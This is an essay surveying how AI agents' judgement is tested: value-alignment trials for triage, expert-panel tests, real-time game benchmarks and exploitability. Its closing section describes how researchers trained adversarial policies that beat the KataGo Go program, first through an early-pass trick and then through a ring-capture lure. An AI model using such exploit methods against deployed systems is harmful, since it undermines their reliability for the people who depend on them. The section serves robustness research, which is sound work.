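Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran related trials in Colchester and at Brize Norton in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants answered desktop scenarios and then worked through a simulated mass-casualty incident in virtual reality. The attributes included merit, affiliation, and the quality and length of patients' future lives. Participants then reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" who was or was not aligned with them, and learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Dstl's March 2026 account gives no results, and Langford wrote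 in the UK Defence Journal that the analysis was still under way.

The American programme has since moved into cyber defence. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the attributes there as trade-offs between confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping systems running). For example, a hospital's security analyst who sees a possible break-in might disconnect a server to protect patients' records or leave it on so that doctors can use it. Kitware is testing agents that make such choices in simulated networks.

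### Skill or preference?

DARPA's In the Moment program measures preferences among defensible choices much better than it measures skill. DARPA's call excluded research on perception and specified that agents would receive each scene's details in a form they could process directly. An agent in these trials therefore never has to notice that a quiet patient is more badly hurt than a screaming one. Klein and his colleagues consider noticing such things to be most of what makes someone an expert.

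DARPA could reply that it never meant to replace tests of competence. McVay and colleagues describe the aim as "AI beyond competence", and two competent medics can disagree about whether to search or stay. This reply is reasonable as long as someone tests competence separately. Otherwise, an agent could earn a perfect alignment score by copying the priorities of an incompetent medic.

Skill and preference are also hard to separate outside a questionnaire. A medic may stay with a patient because he puts the people in front of him first, or because he can see that the patient's airway is about to close. His answer reveals his priorities if the scenario mentions the airway, but if he has to spot the problem himself, his answer also depends on his skill. An evaluator could then mistake an observant medic for one who dislikes searching for other patients.

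Sceptics would add that some apparent preferences are probably mistakes. A medic may always stay because he wrongly believes that searches rarely find anyone, and an agent aligned with him would score well by repeating the mistake.

The same gap exists in cyber defence. The analyst's preference for keeping systems running is defensible, but it doesn't help him tell an intruder from a nurse who has forgotten her password.

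### Script concordance tests

Medical schools have long used a test that comes closer to measuring recognition. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe it as a way to assess how people interpret information in uncertain situations. Examinees read about a case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then learn one new fact. They rate how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the case for the treatment, from −2 (much weaker) to +2 (much stronger). In a version for fire commanders, the hypothesis might be that the water is reaching the fire, and the new fact might be that the smoke is still black after a minute.

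A panel of experts answers the same questions, and an examinee's credit depends on how many of them gave his answer:

$$\text{credit} = \frac{\text{number of experts who gave this answer}}{\text{number who gave the most popular answer}}.$$

If six of ten experts answer −2, three answer −1 and one answers 0, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17. The test allows for disagreement among experts by giving partial credit for minority views.

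Language models have done worse on this test than on ordinary medical exams. PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises a 2025 study in which McCoy and colleagues gave ten models 750 questions. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, GPT-4o came second at 63.9%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. The best models did as well as medical students on several of the tests but not as well as senior residents or attending physicians. Models trained to reason at length chose the extreme answers too often. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, though it usually beat GPT-4o on other medical benchmarks.

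McCoy and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, and they may be right, but the scoring penalises extreme answers whether or not the reasoning behind them is sound. In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage reanalysed examinees' answers and found that people could greatly raise their scores by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have beaten most of the people who used the scale properly. A simple check would be to change each model's −2s to −1s and its +2s to +1s, then rescore the answers. If the models caught up with the physicians, the gap would be due more to how the models used the scale than to how they read the evidence.

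Scores also depend on who sits on the panel. In *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, 985 students had a median score of 69.1 against a panel of 20 residents and 65.4 against 20 experienced physicians. Each panellist has more influence on a small panel. *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark for emergency medicine, uses three physicians because suitable experts are scarce. With three panellists, one physician changing their answer can raise an answer's credit from zero to a half.

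These weaknesses matter more as the test becomes more widely used. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a set of 30 medical benchmarks run on 61 models. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners Using AI-Generated Script Concordance Tests* describes a version in which language models replaced the expert panel, so an agent scored that way would get credit for agreeing with other models.

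### ShadowBox and Maia

Klein's ShadowBox method also compares a trainee with a panel of experts, but it covers more of the judgement. The trainee reads a scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, he ranks a few options, which may be actions, goals or cues to watch, and writes down his reasons. He then sees how the experts ranked the options and why.

An evaluator could score an agent by how closely its rankings match the panel's. For $n$ options, the standard rank correlation is

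$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between the agent's rank and the panel's for each option. If an agent ranks four cues in the same order as the panel except that it swaps the top two, its score is 0.8.

Ranking the cues separately from the actions helps the evaluator see where a mistake comes from. The lieutenant on the overpass, for instance, would probably have ranked the cues well but put the ladder belt too high among the actions. The written reasons are less useful for judging a language model, which may give an expert's reasons for a choice it made on other grounds. Trainees also have time to think about their rankings, so a good score doesn't show that an agent would notice the same cues in two seconds.

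Chess provides far more data on what people do under time pressure. McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson built the Maia models, described in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), to play like people rather than to win. They trained nine networks on online games, each on players of a different strength, and measured how often each network's first choice matched the move the person had played. The best networks matched about half the moves, more than Stockfish or Leela did, and each of the nine did best on players near the strength it was trained on.

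A perfect match rate is impossible, because two players of the same strength often choose different moves in the same position. A high rate doesn't show good chess, because the network for the weakest players matches them partly by making their mistakes. Maia's match rate is therefore a good measure for a training partner that should feel human, but a bad one for an agent that has to win. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also left out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock because people play erratically then, although those moves are directly relevant to fast judgement.

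### Noticing the problem unprompted

All these tests specify what the agent should judge, but a fire captain has to notice for himself that the room is too quiet. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests something similar in office work. It gives language models 223 professional tasks in which the obvious approach is wrong and the instructions don't say so.

In one task, a company receives a takeover offer with a 48-hour deadline and a clause that stops it from talking to other buyers for 60 days. Models tend to estimate the company's value and compare it with the offer. An experienced negotiator would see that a buyer in such a hurry probably thinks the company is worth more than the offer.

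Each task has 15 yes-or-no criteria, five of them mandatory. Another language model checks each criterion separately. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero, and any other answer scores

$$0.40 + 0.35\,g + 0.25\,i,$$

where $g$ and $i$ are the shares it meets of the five "good-to-have" and the five "ideal" criteria. An answer that meets all the mandatory criteria, four of the good-to-have and three of the ideal ones scores 0.83. If it missed one mandatory criterion, it would score nothing.

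Maloo tested 16 models from early 2026 or before, so newer models may do better. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the mandatory criteria in 27.9% of the tasks it completed. The models could explain the relevant idea when asked about it directly, and answers that met the mandatory criteria usually scored about 80%. So the models mostly failed because they didn't notice what kind of problem they had.

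This is much closer to the skill that the field researchers describe, and many of the tasks involve an opponent with something to hide. But the score still depends on opinion. Practitioners checked that the tasks were realistic, and Maloo chose the final criteria from lists that language models had drafted. The criteria target mistakes that should lead to trouble, such as a performance plan that a litigious employee could use in court, but no one tested whether they actually do. The 27.9% would also be easier to interpret alongside scores from experienced negotiators and managers given the same files and instructions.

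An agent's score can depend heavily on when it is evaluated. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports on a recent study in which language models gave the correct final diagnosis over 90% of the time when they had complete information about a patient, but failed to give an adequate list of possible diagnoses over 80% of the time. A benchmark that scored only the final diagnosis would have missed this failure, which matters in an emergency because a doctor has to act before the information is complete.

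### Scoring a judge without the right answers

David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure in *Empirical Assessment of Expertise* (2003) that needs neither results nor a panel. They reasoned that an expert should give different answers to different cases and the same answer when a case comes up again. Their measure, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, builds on a ratio that the statistician William Cochran had used to compare measuring scales. In a simple form, it is

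$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{variance of the judge's average ratings for different cases}}{\text{average variance of the judge's repeated ratings of the same case}}.$$

Suppose two fire commanders watch recordings of three fires and rate, from 0 to 10, the danger that the floor will collapse. They see each recording twice, with enough time between viewings that they don't recognise it.

| | Kitchen fire | Attic fire | Basement fire | Variance between fires | Variance between repeats | CWS |
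|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander A | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 9 | 0.5 | 18 |
| Commander B | 4, 7 | 3, 6 | 5, 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.22 |

B's ratings differ more between two viewings of the same fire than between different fires, so he probably can't judge this danger, though A might be able to.

But suppose a third commander goes by how much flame he can see in the room, which is the wrong rule when the fire is underneath it. He rates the kitchen fire 8 and 9, the attic fire 5 and 6, and the basement fire 2 and 3. His index is also 18, even though he ranks the fires in the reverse order to A. So a high index doesn't prove that a judge has skill, although a low one can reveal that he has none.

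The index is even less informative about software. A program that always gives the same answer to the same input has no variation between repeats, so its index is infinite as long as it doesn't rate every case the same, even if its rule is absurd. To get a useful number, an evaluator would have to change something irrelevant between repeats, such as the colour of a penalty taker's shirt. Language models often fail such checks. When Warner and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers in one medical test, Grok 4's scores differed by 11 percentage points between runs, compared with two when the order stayed the same.

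Consistency can also be a weakness against an opponent. Good poker players sometimes vary how they play the same hand so that opponents can't predict them, and this would lower their score on the index. An evaluator should therefore apply the index to a player's beliefs, such as how likely an opponent is to be bluffing, rather than to the player's actions.

### Choosing a yardstick by experiment

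Researchers could settle much of this dispute in a setting where long-run results are available, such as online blitz chess. They would recruit players and agents ranging from weak to much stronger than any human. Each participant would take a short version of every test, with a few hundred positions and a panel of strong players. The participants would then play thousands of games, and the researchers would see which test best predicted the winners.

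Field researchers would expect agreement with the panel on a position's important features to predict results well, particularly in unusual positions. Sceptics would expect the panel's confident opinions to add little to a simple measure of consistency and known errors. Machine-learning researchers would expect agreement to work only up to the panel's own level, after which better players would start to lose marks. If they are right, the experiment would also show roughly at what level of play developers should stop using experts to score an agent. Chess players can't hide their pieces, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with poker before anyone relies on the answer for air defence.

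Triage needs a different experiment, one that tests whether medics delegate to skilled agents or to agents that share their priorities. Kitware already tests its agents on patients generated by a physiological simulator, so an evaluator could count how many simulated patients survive. Medics would choose among four agents, one for each combination of skilled or unskilled and aligned or not aligned with them. The agents would have to find the injuries themselves, and the medics would see the agents' decisions but not the survival figures. If medics often chose the unskilled, aligned agent over the skilled, unaligned one, it would be dangerous to judge agents by DARPA's measure, willingness to delegate. If they nearly always put skill first and used alignment only to decide between equally skilled agents, that measure would be a sensible addition to a count of survivors.

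## How time pressure changes the comparison between agents

Neither ShadowBox nor Maia covers decisions made under severe time pressure. Tests like these measure fast judgement only if those who judge well with time to think also judge well without it. That is largely true of people but often false of AI agents, because some agents take hundreds of times longer than others to answer.

### Chess players in a hurry

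Chess provides good evidence because the same people play at different speeds. A player has two or three minutes per move in a tournament game and about seven seconds in five-minute blitz.

*Time Pressure, Skill, and Move Quality in Chess* (Calderwood, Klein and Crandall, 1988) found that weaker club players made poor moves 11% of the time at tournament pace and 25% of the time in blitz. For masters the figures were 7% and 8%. The recognition-primed decision model predicts this pattern, since experts who rely on recognition should lose little when they can't deliberate. But the study covered only a handful of players.

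Chabris and Hearst (2003), by contrast, concluded in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search* that looking ahead matters at least as much as recognising patterns, because grandmasters blundered more when they had less time. They used a chess program to find the blunders of 23 grandmasters, counting any move that worsened the player's position by at least a pawn and a half. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves at tournament pace and 6.85, or 36% more, in rapid games, in which each player had less than half an hour.

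The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The rise from 7% to 8% is a relative increase of about 14%, and a study of so few players couldn't reliably distinguish that from an increase of 36%. The studies also used different standards for errors. Calderwood and colleagues counted about one in 14 of the masters' moves as poor, while the program counted one in 200 of the grandmasters' moves as a blunder. Under time pressure, masters may play most moves as well as usual but make rare, serious mistakes more often, and the same pattern would matter a great deal for a fire commander.

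Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, asked whether the players who are best at normal chess are also best at blitz. In blitz tournaments, where players had less than 5% of the normal time, results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings, a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation, if both kinds of skill follow a bell curve, the better of two randomly chosen players at normal chess would also be better at blitz about 86% of the time.

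The correlation between slow and blitz play is strong evidence that a slow test predicts fast play well, but it doesn't show that deliberation adds little, because everyone could play far worse in blitz and still rank in the same order. Seven seconds also leaves time for some calculation, and the correlation would be lower among players of nearly equal strength.

*The Effects of Time Pressure on Chess Skill* (van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas, 2007) examined games on an internet server and in world championship matches. The less time the players had, the less well the difference in their ratings predicted who won. The researchers inferred that slow thinking is at least as important to strong players as to weak ones. Alternatively, hurried players may make more random mistakes, which would make results harder to predict whichever kind of thinking the ratings reflect.

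In *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) measured the benefit of deliberation more directly by comparing the first move a player mentioned with the move the player finally chose. Experts and weaker players both improved on their first idea, in easy problems as well as hard ones. This need not conflict with Klein's finding that chess players often started with a playable move, since a playable move may not be the best one. Moxley and colleagues also used tactical problems with a clear best move, where calculation helps more than it does in most positions.

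Deliberation improves even experts' moves, but it mostly leaves their rankings unchanged, so a slow test can also be used to rank human experts at fast play. This probably works because people think at broadly similar speeds and because the practice that makes them good at slow chess also makes them good at fast chess. Neither condition necessarily holds for agents.

### The same games on two clocks

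*The World Won't Wait* introduces RealtimeBench, which tests agents on 180 tasks in six types of video game, first with the game paused while the agent decides and then with it running. The games are Mario, Snake, Tetris, an obstacle course, a river shooter and a game of flapping a bird between pipes. Agents read a text description of the current state and choose from a list of legal actions. In the live version, each action continues until the next one arrives. The score is the agent's progress as a percentage of a fixed target, such as 25 pipes, averaged over the six games.

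The main comparison is between GPT-6.1-sol, a language model that reasons before answering, and Jev, a faster model that only scores the available choices. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they were paused, but Jev did better in all six when they were running, with an average score of 13.51 to GPT-6.1-sol's 1.51.

GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response and Jev about half a second. In Snake, the snake moves one square every two-thirds of a second, so it would travel about 28 squares before GPT-6.1-sol responded. GPT-6.1-sol's live score in Snake is equivalent to one piece of food in ten games. Even a response in under a second can be too slow. In one recorded game, an agent chose to turn left, which was safe when it observed the board. But the snake moved down one square during the 824 milliseconds the agent took to answer, and the turn led it into a fatal obstacle.

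Once an agent is roughly fast enough for the game, though, the quality of its choices seems to matter more than answering half a second sooner. Of the ten fast models tested, the quickest answered in a quarter of a second and scored 7.42. StartLux 27B had the highest score, 16.62, but was one of the slowest of the ten, at 0.82 seconds.

The comparison also reflects the models' settings as much as the models themselves. GPT-6.1-sol ran at medium reasoning effort, and a developer who wanted it to play live would probably lower that first. Its score of 1.51 shows that nobody should deploy it at this setting in a fast game, but the model may do better at another setting.

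The bird game was the only game in which Jev did better live than paused, which suggests another way to cope with delay. In that game, an agent sends a schedule of flaps instead of one action at a time, so the bird can keep flying while the agent works out the next schedule. This may explain Jev's result, though nobody tested it separately. Human experts similarly prepare for what they expect to happen next.

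### Lessons written between games

A slow model can also do its thinking before the game starts. In StarSkirmish, models do this by writing a bot, whereas in the second half of *The World Won't Wait* GPT-6.1-sol writes instructions for Jev. The method has four steps:

1. Jev plays a set of practice tasks live, and the system records what it saw, what it chose and how late each action was.
2. GPT-6.1-sol studies the failures. It goes back to saved moments in those games, with the clock paused or slowed, and tries other actions to see what would have worked.
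3. It drafts instructions, Jev tries them at full speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revises them in light of what happens.
4. Jev plays a separate set of tasks with the new instructions. They replace the old ones only if its average score goes up.

One such instruction for Mario is to release the jump button before trying to jump again. GPT-6.1-sol isn't used in the final test, so Jev doesn't have to wait for it.

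After two rounds, Jev's average on tasks kept back for testing rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. Practice seems to have been essential. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote instructions after one round just from reading about Jev's failures, the average was 13.08, slightly worse than with no new instructions. It was 14.14 when only the teacher practised, 13.07 when only Jev did, and 19.35 when both did. The versions with more practice also used more computing, so some of the gain may come from the extra computing rather than from both practising.

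This bears on the dispute about tacit knowledge because Jev's weights never changed, so all its improvement came from written instructions. Dreyfus and Dreyfus would expect such rules to produce a competent beginner, and a score of 24 out of 100 is consistent with that. But the rules did help an agent that had about half a second to act, even though the teacher that wrote them was far too slow to play the game. Similarly, a football coach who could never save a penalty might help a goalkeeper, provided he watches the keeper try out his advice.

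The instructions also raised other models' average scores, but the gains were uneven across games. StartLux 4B went from 12.22 to 25.05, with over 80% of the gain coming from the obstacle course. StartLux 27B improved overall but got worse in two games. Each game had ten test tasks, so large swings in a single game are unsurprising. The method also requires saved moments that the teacher can replay, which developers can get from a video game but not from a real fire.

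### Late decisions and bad decisions

An agent that does worse under time pressure may be choosing well but too late, or choosing badly. Developers need to know which, because the first problem calls for a faster agent and the second for better training. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart.

The experiment measured the percentage of shots that hit in a scene from the shooting game *Doom*. The expert, or teacher, is a short program that reads the enemies' exact coordinates. The learned agent is a small network trained to imitate the teacher using only a brief description of the scene. It usually decides in about two milliseconds, while the game advances every 28.6 milliseconds.

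The trick is to add a third player, a teacher that has to wait. Before each action, this player sends the learned agent the same request that the game would send, waits for the answer, throws it away and does what the teacher would do. It therefore decides like the teacher but acts about as late as the learned agent. If $a$ is accuracy, $T_0$ the teacher without a delay, $S$ the teacher that waits and $D$ the learned agent, then

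$$a(T_0) - a(D) = \underbrace{a(T_0) - a(S)}_{\text{cost of waiting}} + \underbrace{a(S) - a(D)}_{\text{cost of worse decisions}}.$$

In the first study, 95.5% of the teacher's shots hit, compared with 86.8% for the waiting teacher and 80.0% for the learned agent. Waiting therefore lowered the hit rate by 8.7 percentage points, and worse decisions lowered it by a further 6.8. Shin and colleagues then repeated the comparison on the same computer and on a second one.

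| | Windows computer (three studies) | Linux computer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | 6.5 to 8.7 points | None (−0.1) |
| Cost of worse decisions | 6.3 to 8.6 points | 5.6 points |

The agent, the teacher and the game were the same on the Windows and Linux computers, but the Windows computer often responded late. In the largest study, 7% to 9% of the game's steps on Windows passed without a new decision from the slower players, compared with fewer than 0.1% on Linux. The Windows computer therefore caused half of the agent's apparent problem there. Readers of a benchmark that reports one live score per agent could easily mistake a problem with the computer for a problem with the agent.

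The split is valid only if the waiting teacher and the learned agent wait equally long, and in two of the first study's five pairs of runs they didn't. Shin and colleagues therefore recorded the delays from the Windows computer and imposed the same ones on every player on the Linux computer. Worse decisions then led to a loss of 5.8 points over 100 new games, close to the earlier figures. Waiting led to a loss of 9.8 points, which confirms that the delays hurt performance.

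Many evaluators use a shortcut that would have missed most of this. They pause the game, measure how long the agent takes to respond, and then hold its previous action for as many whole steps as would have passed in that time. Since the learned agent usually responds within one step, this method gives it almost no delay. With the shortcut, the agent's measured accuracy was 98.6% on games where its live accuracy was 83.8%.

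The agent seems to make worse decisions because of how it learned. It chose the teacher's action 98.4% of the time in situations from the teacher's games, but only 88.8% in situations from its own. A small mistake takes it into a situation the teacher never reached, so it has no example to follow. Shin and colleagues let the agent play, had the teacher label what the agent should have done at each point, and retrained it. On new games, this improved accuracy by 2.6 points on one computer and 3.1 on the other. Adding the same amount of data from the teacher's own games didn't help. Recordings of expert goalkeepers would have the same gap, because good keepers rarely get into the positions that poor ones have to recover from.

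"Worse" here means worse than this teacher. In another *Doom* scene, where the teacher runs down a corridor and never shoots, the learned agent outscored the teacher. Retraining the agent to agree more closely with the teacher didn't help.

The effect of a delay also depends on what happens to a late decision. In a simulated factory, the agent had 400 milliseconds to reject a defective part before the part went through automatically. Delays of up to 380 milliseconds did not affect the teacher's results, and within that range the agent did worse because it made worse decisions. At delays of 400 milliseconds or more, the teacher and the agent did equally badly because neither rejected anything in time. A penalty kick is more like the factory than like *Doom*. A keeper who moves slightly late may still reach a slow shot, but for most shots there is a moment after which good judgement no longer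 helps.

### Contests in which both sides are thinking

When two agents play each other, the opponent's delays matter too. In *Beyond Scaling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one-on-one contests between nine language models in a war game on a map of hexagons, where each side sees only what its units can see. All nine played both a turn-based version, with unlimited time to think, and a real-time version, in which the battle continued while they thought.

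| Model | Games won, taking turns | Games won, in real time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 81% | 62% |
| GLM-4.6 | 71% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 39% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 23% | 73% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 14% | 34% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.07, so a model's rank in one version barely predicts its rank in the other. For chess players, Burns found a correlation of up to 0.9. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, and they faced some different opponents in each version. Still, one model that won every game without time pressure finished 17th of 18 under it.

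The reason is fairly clear from the two Qwen3-30B-A3B models, which are versions of the same model with and without extended reasoning. In a separate comparison, the version without extended reasoning took 492 actions per game, and the version with it took 95. Server speed also matters. Li and colleagues attribute GLM-4.6's success in real time partly to a very fast server, which another user might not have.

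A second set of contests produced a different pattern. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, put models in a shooting game with four characters. The game either waits for every model to answer, or moves on every 250 milliseconds, or moves on every 40 milliseconds. These are the models' scores, from 0 to 1, when the aim is to be the last survivor:

| Model | Typical response time | Game waits | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
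|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9 s | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.10 s | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.06 s | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Here the ranking never changes, and the slowest model wins throughout. The two fast models were too weak to benefit from their speed, since at most 4% of their shots hit anything. Time pressure can change a ranking only if some of the faster agents are reasonably competent.

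The weak models' scores rise slightly as the game speeds up, but their play doesn't improve. In a related experiment, the score of a player that acted at random also rose, from 0.09 to 0.12, because its opponents got worse and it survived longer. A score from this kind of contest therefore can't show whether an agent handled the time pressure well or only faced opponents who handled it worse.

The cooperative version avoids the problem because four copies of one model work together to collect coins. When the game waited, Gemini-3.1 Pro scored 0.78 and a simple bot with hand-written rules scored 0.33. Gemini's score fell to 0.13 with 250-millisecond steps and 0.04 with 40-millisecond steps, while the bot scored 0.34 at both speeds.

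Some of Gemini's collapse comes from how the test handles the time between answers. In ROAR, each answer controls a character for one step, and the character then stands still until the next answer arrives. With 40-millisecond steps, a model that takes 3.2 seconds to answer acts in about one step out of 80. In RealtimeBench and *Doom*, the last action continues until the next answer. Standing still is a poor default in a gunfight but a fairly good one at the edge of a cliff, so the choice of default can favour one agent over another for reasons unrelated to judgement.

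Wang and colleagues also tested whether extra reasoning was worth the delay, by giving two models a memory and several steps of thought before each action. These additions lengthened Gemini-3.1 Pro's typical response from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. They improved its play when the game waited for it, hardly helped with 250-millisecond game steps, and did harm with 40-millisecond ones. Qwen-3.5 9B still answered in under a fifth of a second with the additions and benefited from them even in real time. More deliberation therefore helps as long as it fits into the time available, which is roughly what the studies of chess players suggest about people.

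### Holding agents to human limits

Many agents react faster than people. Swift, the racing drone, reacted much faster than the pilots it beat. An evaluator who wants to compare judgement rather than speed can slow such an agent down.

In *At Human Speed* (2018), Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum imposed a human reaction time on agents that play the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*. Standard training methods produced much weaker agents under this delay. The researchers recovered much of the loss by adding a network that predicted the state of the game when an action would take effect. The delay therefore made anticipation necessary, as it is for a goalkeeper facing a penalty kick. An agent with instant reactions can do without anticipation, so a test that allows such reactions may never reveal whether the agent can anticipate.

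Elon Musk made the best-known proposal for a match under human limits in November 2025. He wanted Grok 5, a model his company xAI was developing, to play the best human team at *League of Legends*, a game between two teams of five. Grok would watch the monitor through a camera with no better than normal eyesight. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), it would also react and click no faster than a person, and would have to learn the game by reading and experimenting. T1, the reigning world champions, replied that they were ready.

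The match doesn't appear to have taken place. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) gave the first quarter of 2026 as the expected release date for Grok 5, but SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's new flagship in August was Grok 4.6. In early November, the newest of the seven Grok models listed in 송's *xAI, 워터마킹 반대하더니 그록 API 7개 모델 텍스트에 11월 7일 워터마크 심는다* (2026) was 4.7. An unreleased version could have played in private, but a match against T1 would have been hard to keep secret.

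The proposed terms are still useful because they cover perception as well as speed. An earlier OpenAI agent beat OG, the *Dota 2* world champions, 2–0 (lolnow.gg, *Elon Musk wants Grok 5 to play against the "best human team"*, 2025). That agent received the game state as data, so it never had to find anything on a screen. The agents in RealtimeBench don't have to either, because they read text. Such tests leave out noticing cues, which Klein emphasises.

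But the terms leave gaps. A limit on the average click rate would allow bursts that no person could manage. For example, an agent limited to 300 clicks a minute could do nothing for 50 seconds and then click 30 times a second for ten. The right reaction time is also unclear. Wang and colleagues chose their 250-millisecond steps because people need about that long to respond to a single expected signal, but people take longer when they have to choose between responses. And T1's five players have to coordinate by talking, but one model controlling all five characters would not.

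A limit on reaction speed would not affect many language models, because they are already slower than people. Gemini-3.1 Pro's typical response takes over ten times as long as a simple human reaction. Human limits also don't belong in every test. A network defender choosing software to block intruders benefits from instant reactions, so he needs to know how well an agent performs at its own speed. A researcher studying judgement needs to know how well it performs when limited to human speed.

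### What a fair test must hold fixed

A fair test of fast judgement would give every agent the same situations twice, once with the world paused while the agent thinks and once with it moving. The computer, the connection and any other running software should stay the same, because Shin and colleagues found that changing the computer could remove half of an agent's loss. The evaluator also has to set a default action that suits the task for the time an agent spends thinking. A goalkeeper might hold his position, and an aircraft might stay on course.

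The agents should all receive the same information in the same form. If human experts take part, that form should be a picture rather than a list of coordinates. The agents should also face the same opponents, running at a fixed speed, so that no agent's score improves because an opponent has slowed down.

Evaluators can easily overlook differences in preparation. Jev's score rose by over ten points with instructions written beforehand, so an evaluator who lets only one agent prepare is partly measuring the preparation. Reasoning effort can also affect scores, so the evaluator should run each model at several levels and report its best live score along with the level that produced it.

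With these things fixed, the evaluator can add a version of Shin and colleagues' waiting teacher in which a human expert replaces the program. The expert would play once normally and once with the agent's delay added between his controls and the game. He would first need to practise with the delay, because people learn to act early when they know their actions will arrive late. If the agent matches the delayed expert but loses to the undelayed one, its judgement is good enough and it needs to be faster. If it also loses to the delayed expert, a faster computer won't be enough.

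## What an adapting opponent reveals that a fixed test does not

Giving every agent the same opponents makes a comparison fair, but it leaves out opponents who try to work out how a particular agent loses. Agents will face such opponents outside the test. A penalty taker can watch video of a keeper's past dives, and an intruder can get a copy of the software that guards a network and practise against it for months. The machine-learning researchers' case relies heavily on win rates, so it matters whether those rates hold up against an opponent who has prepared like this.

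### How much a policy can lose

Exploitability is how much a policy loses, relative to optimal play, to the opponent best suited to beat it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v,$$

where $u(\pi', \pi)$ is the average amount that an opponent playing $\pi'$ wins from it, and $v$ is what the opponent would win if both sides played optimally. In a game that treats both players alike, such as rock-paper-scissors, $v$ is zero.

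Suppose someone playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent's average gain per round |
|---|---|
| Rock | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| Paper | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Scissors | 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25 |

Against an opponent who chooses at random, this player breaks even, as does someone who plays all three moves equally often. But an opponent who always plays paper wins 0.25 a round from him on average, so his exploitability is 0.25, while the evenly mixed player's is zero. The two would score the same on a benchmark with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players. If the benchmark had more scissors players than paper players, the exploitable player would score higher.

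An agent with low exploitability can still win less than it could. In *go lives*, Lantz gives the example of a poker player who plays perfectly against a drunk tourist. To win more, he has to depart from perfect play, which gives a sharper opponent something to exploit. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how an agent does on average and how badly it can lose.

In small games, a computer can calculate the exact best strategy against a given agent. Go has too many possible positions for this (about $10^{172}$), so researchers instead train an opponent against the agent and measure how much it wins. The result is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because a better opponent might win more.

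### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program, and it learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo and trained an attacker to beat it. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the attacker started out playing at random, it trained first against an early, weak version of KataGo, then against stronger versions, and finally against versions that searched more.

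The first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing early. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained a new attacker.

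The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. Training took 14% as much computing as KataGo's. These are the win rates against the original KataGo:

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
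| 10 million | 72% |

At 4,096 positions a move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. The attacker still wins about 97% of games at this setting, an average score of about 0.94 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The last two rows rest on only 50 games each, but they show that more search helps without removing the problem. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. An agent that has to act in a fraction of a second is closer to the top row, where the attacker won every game.

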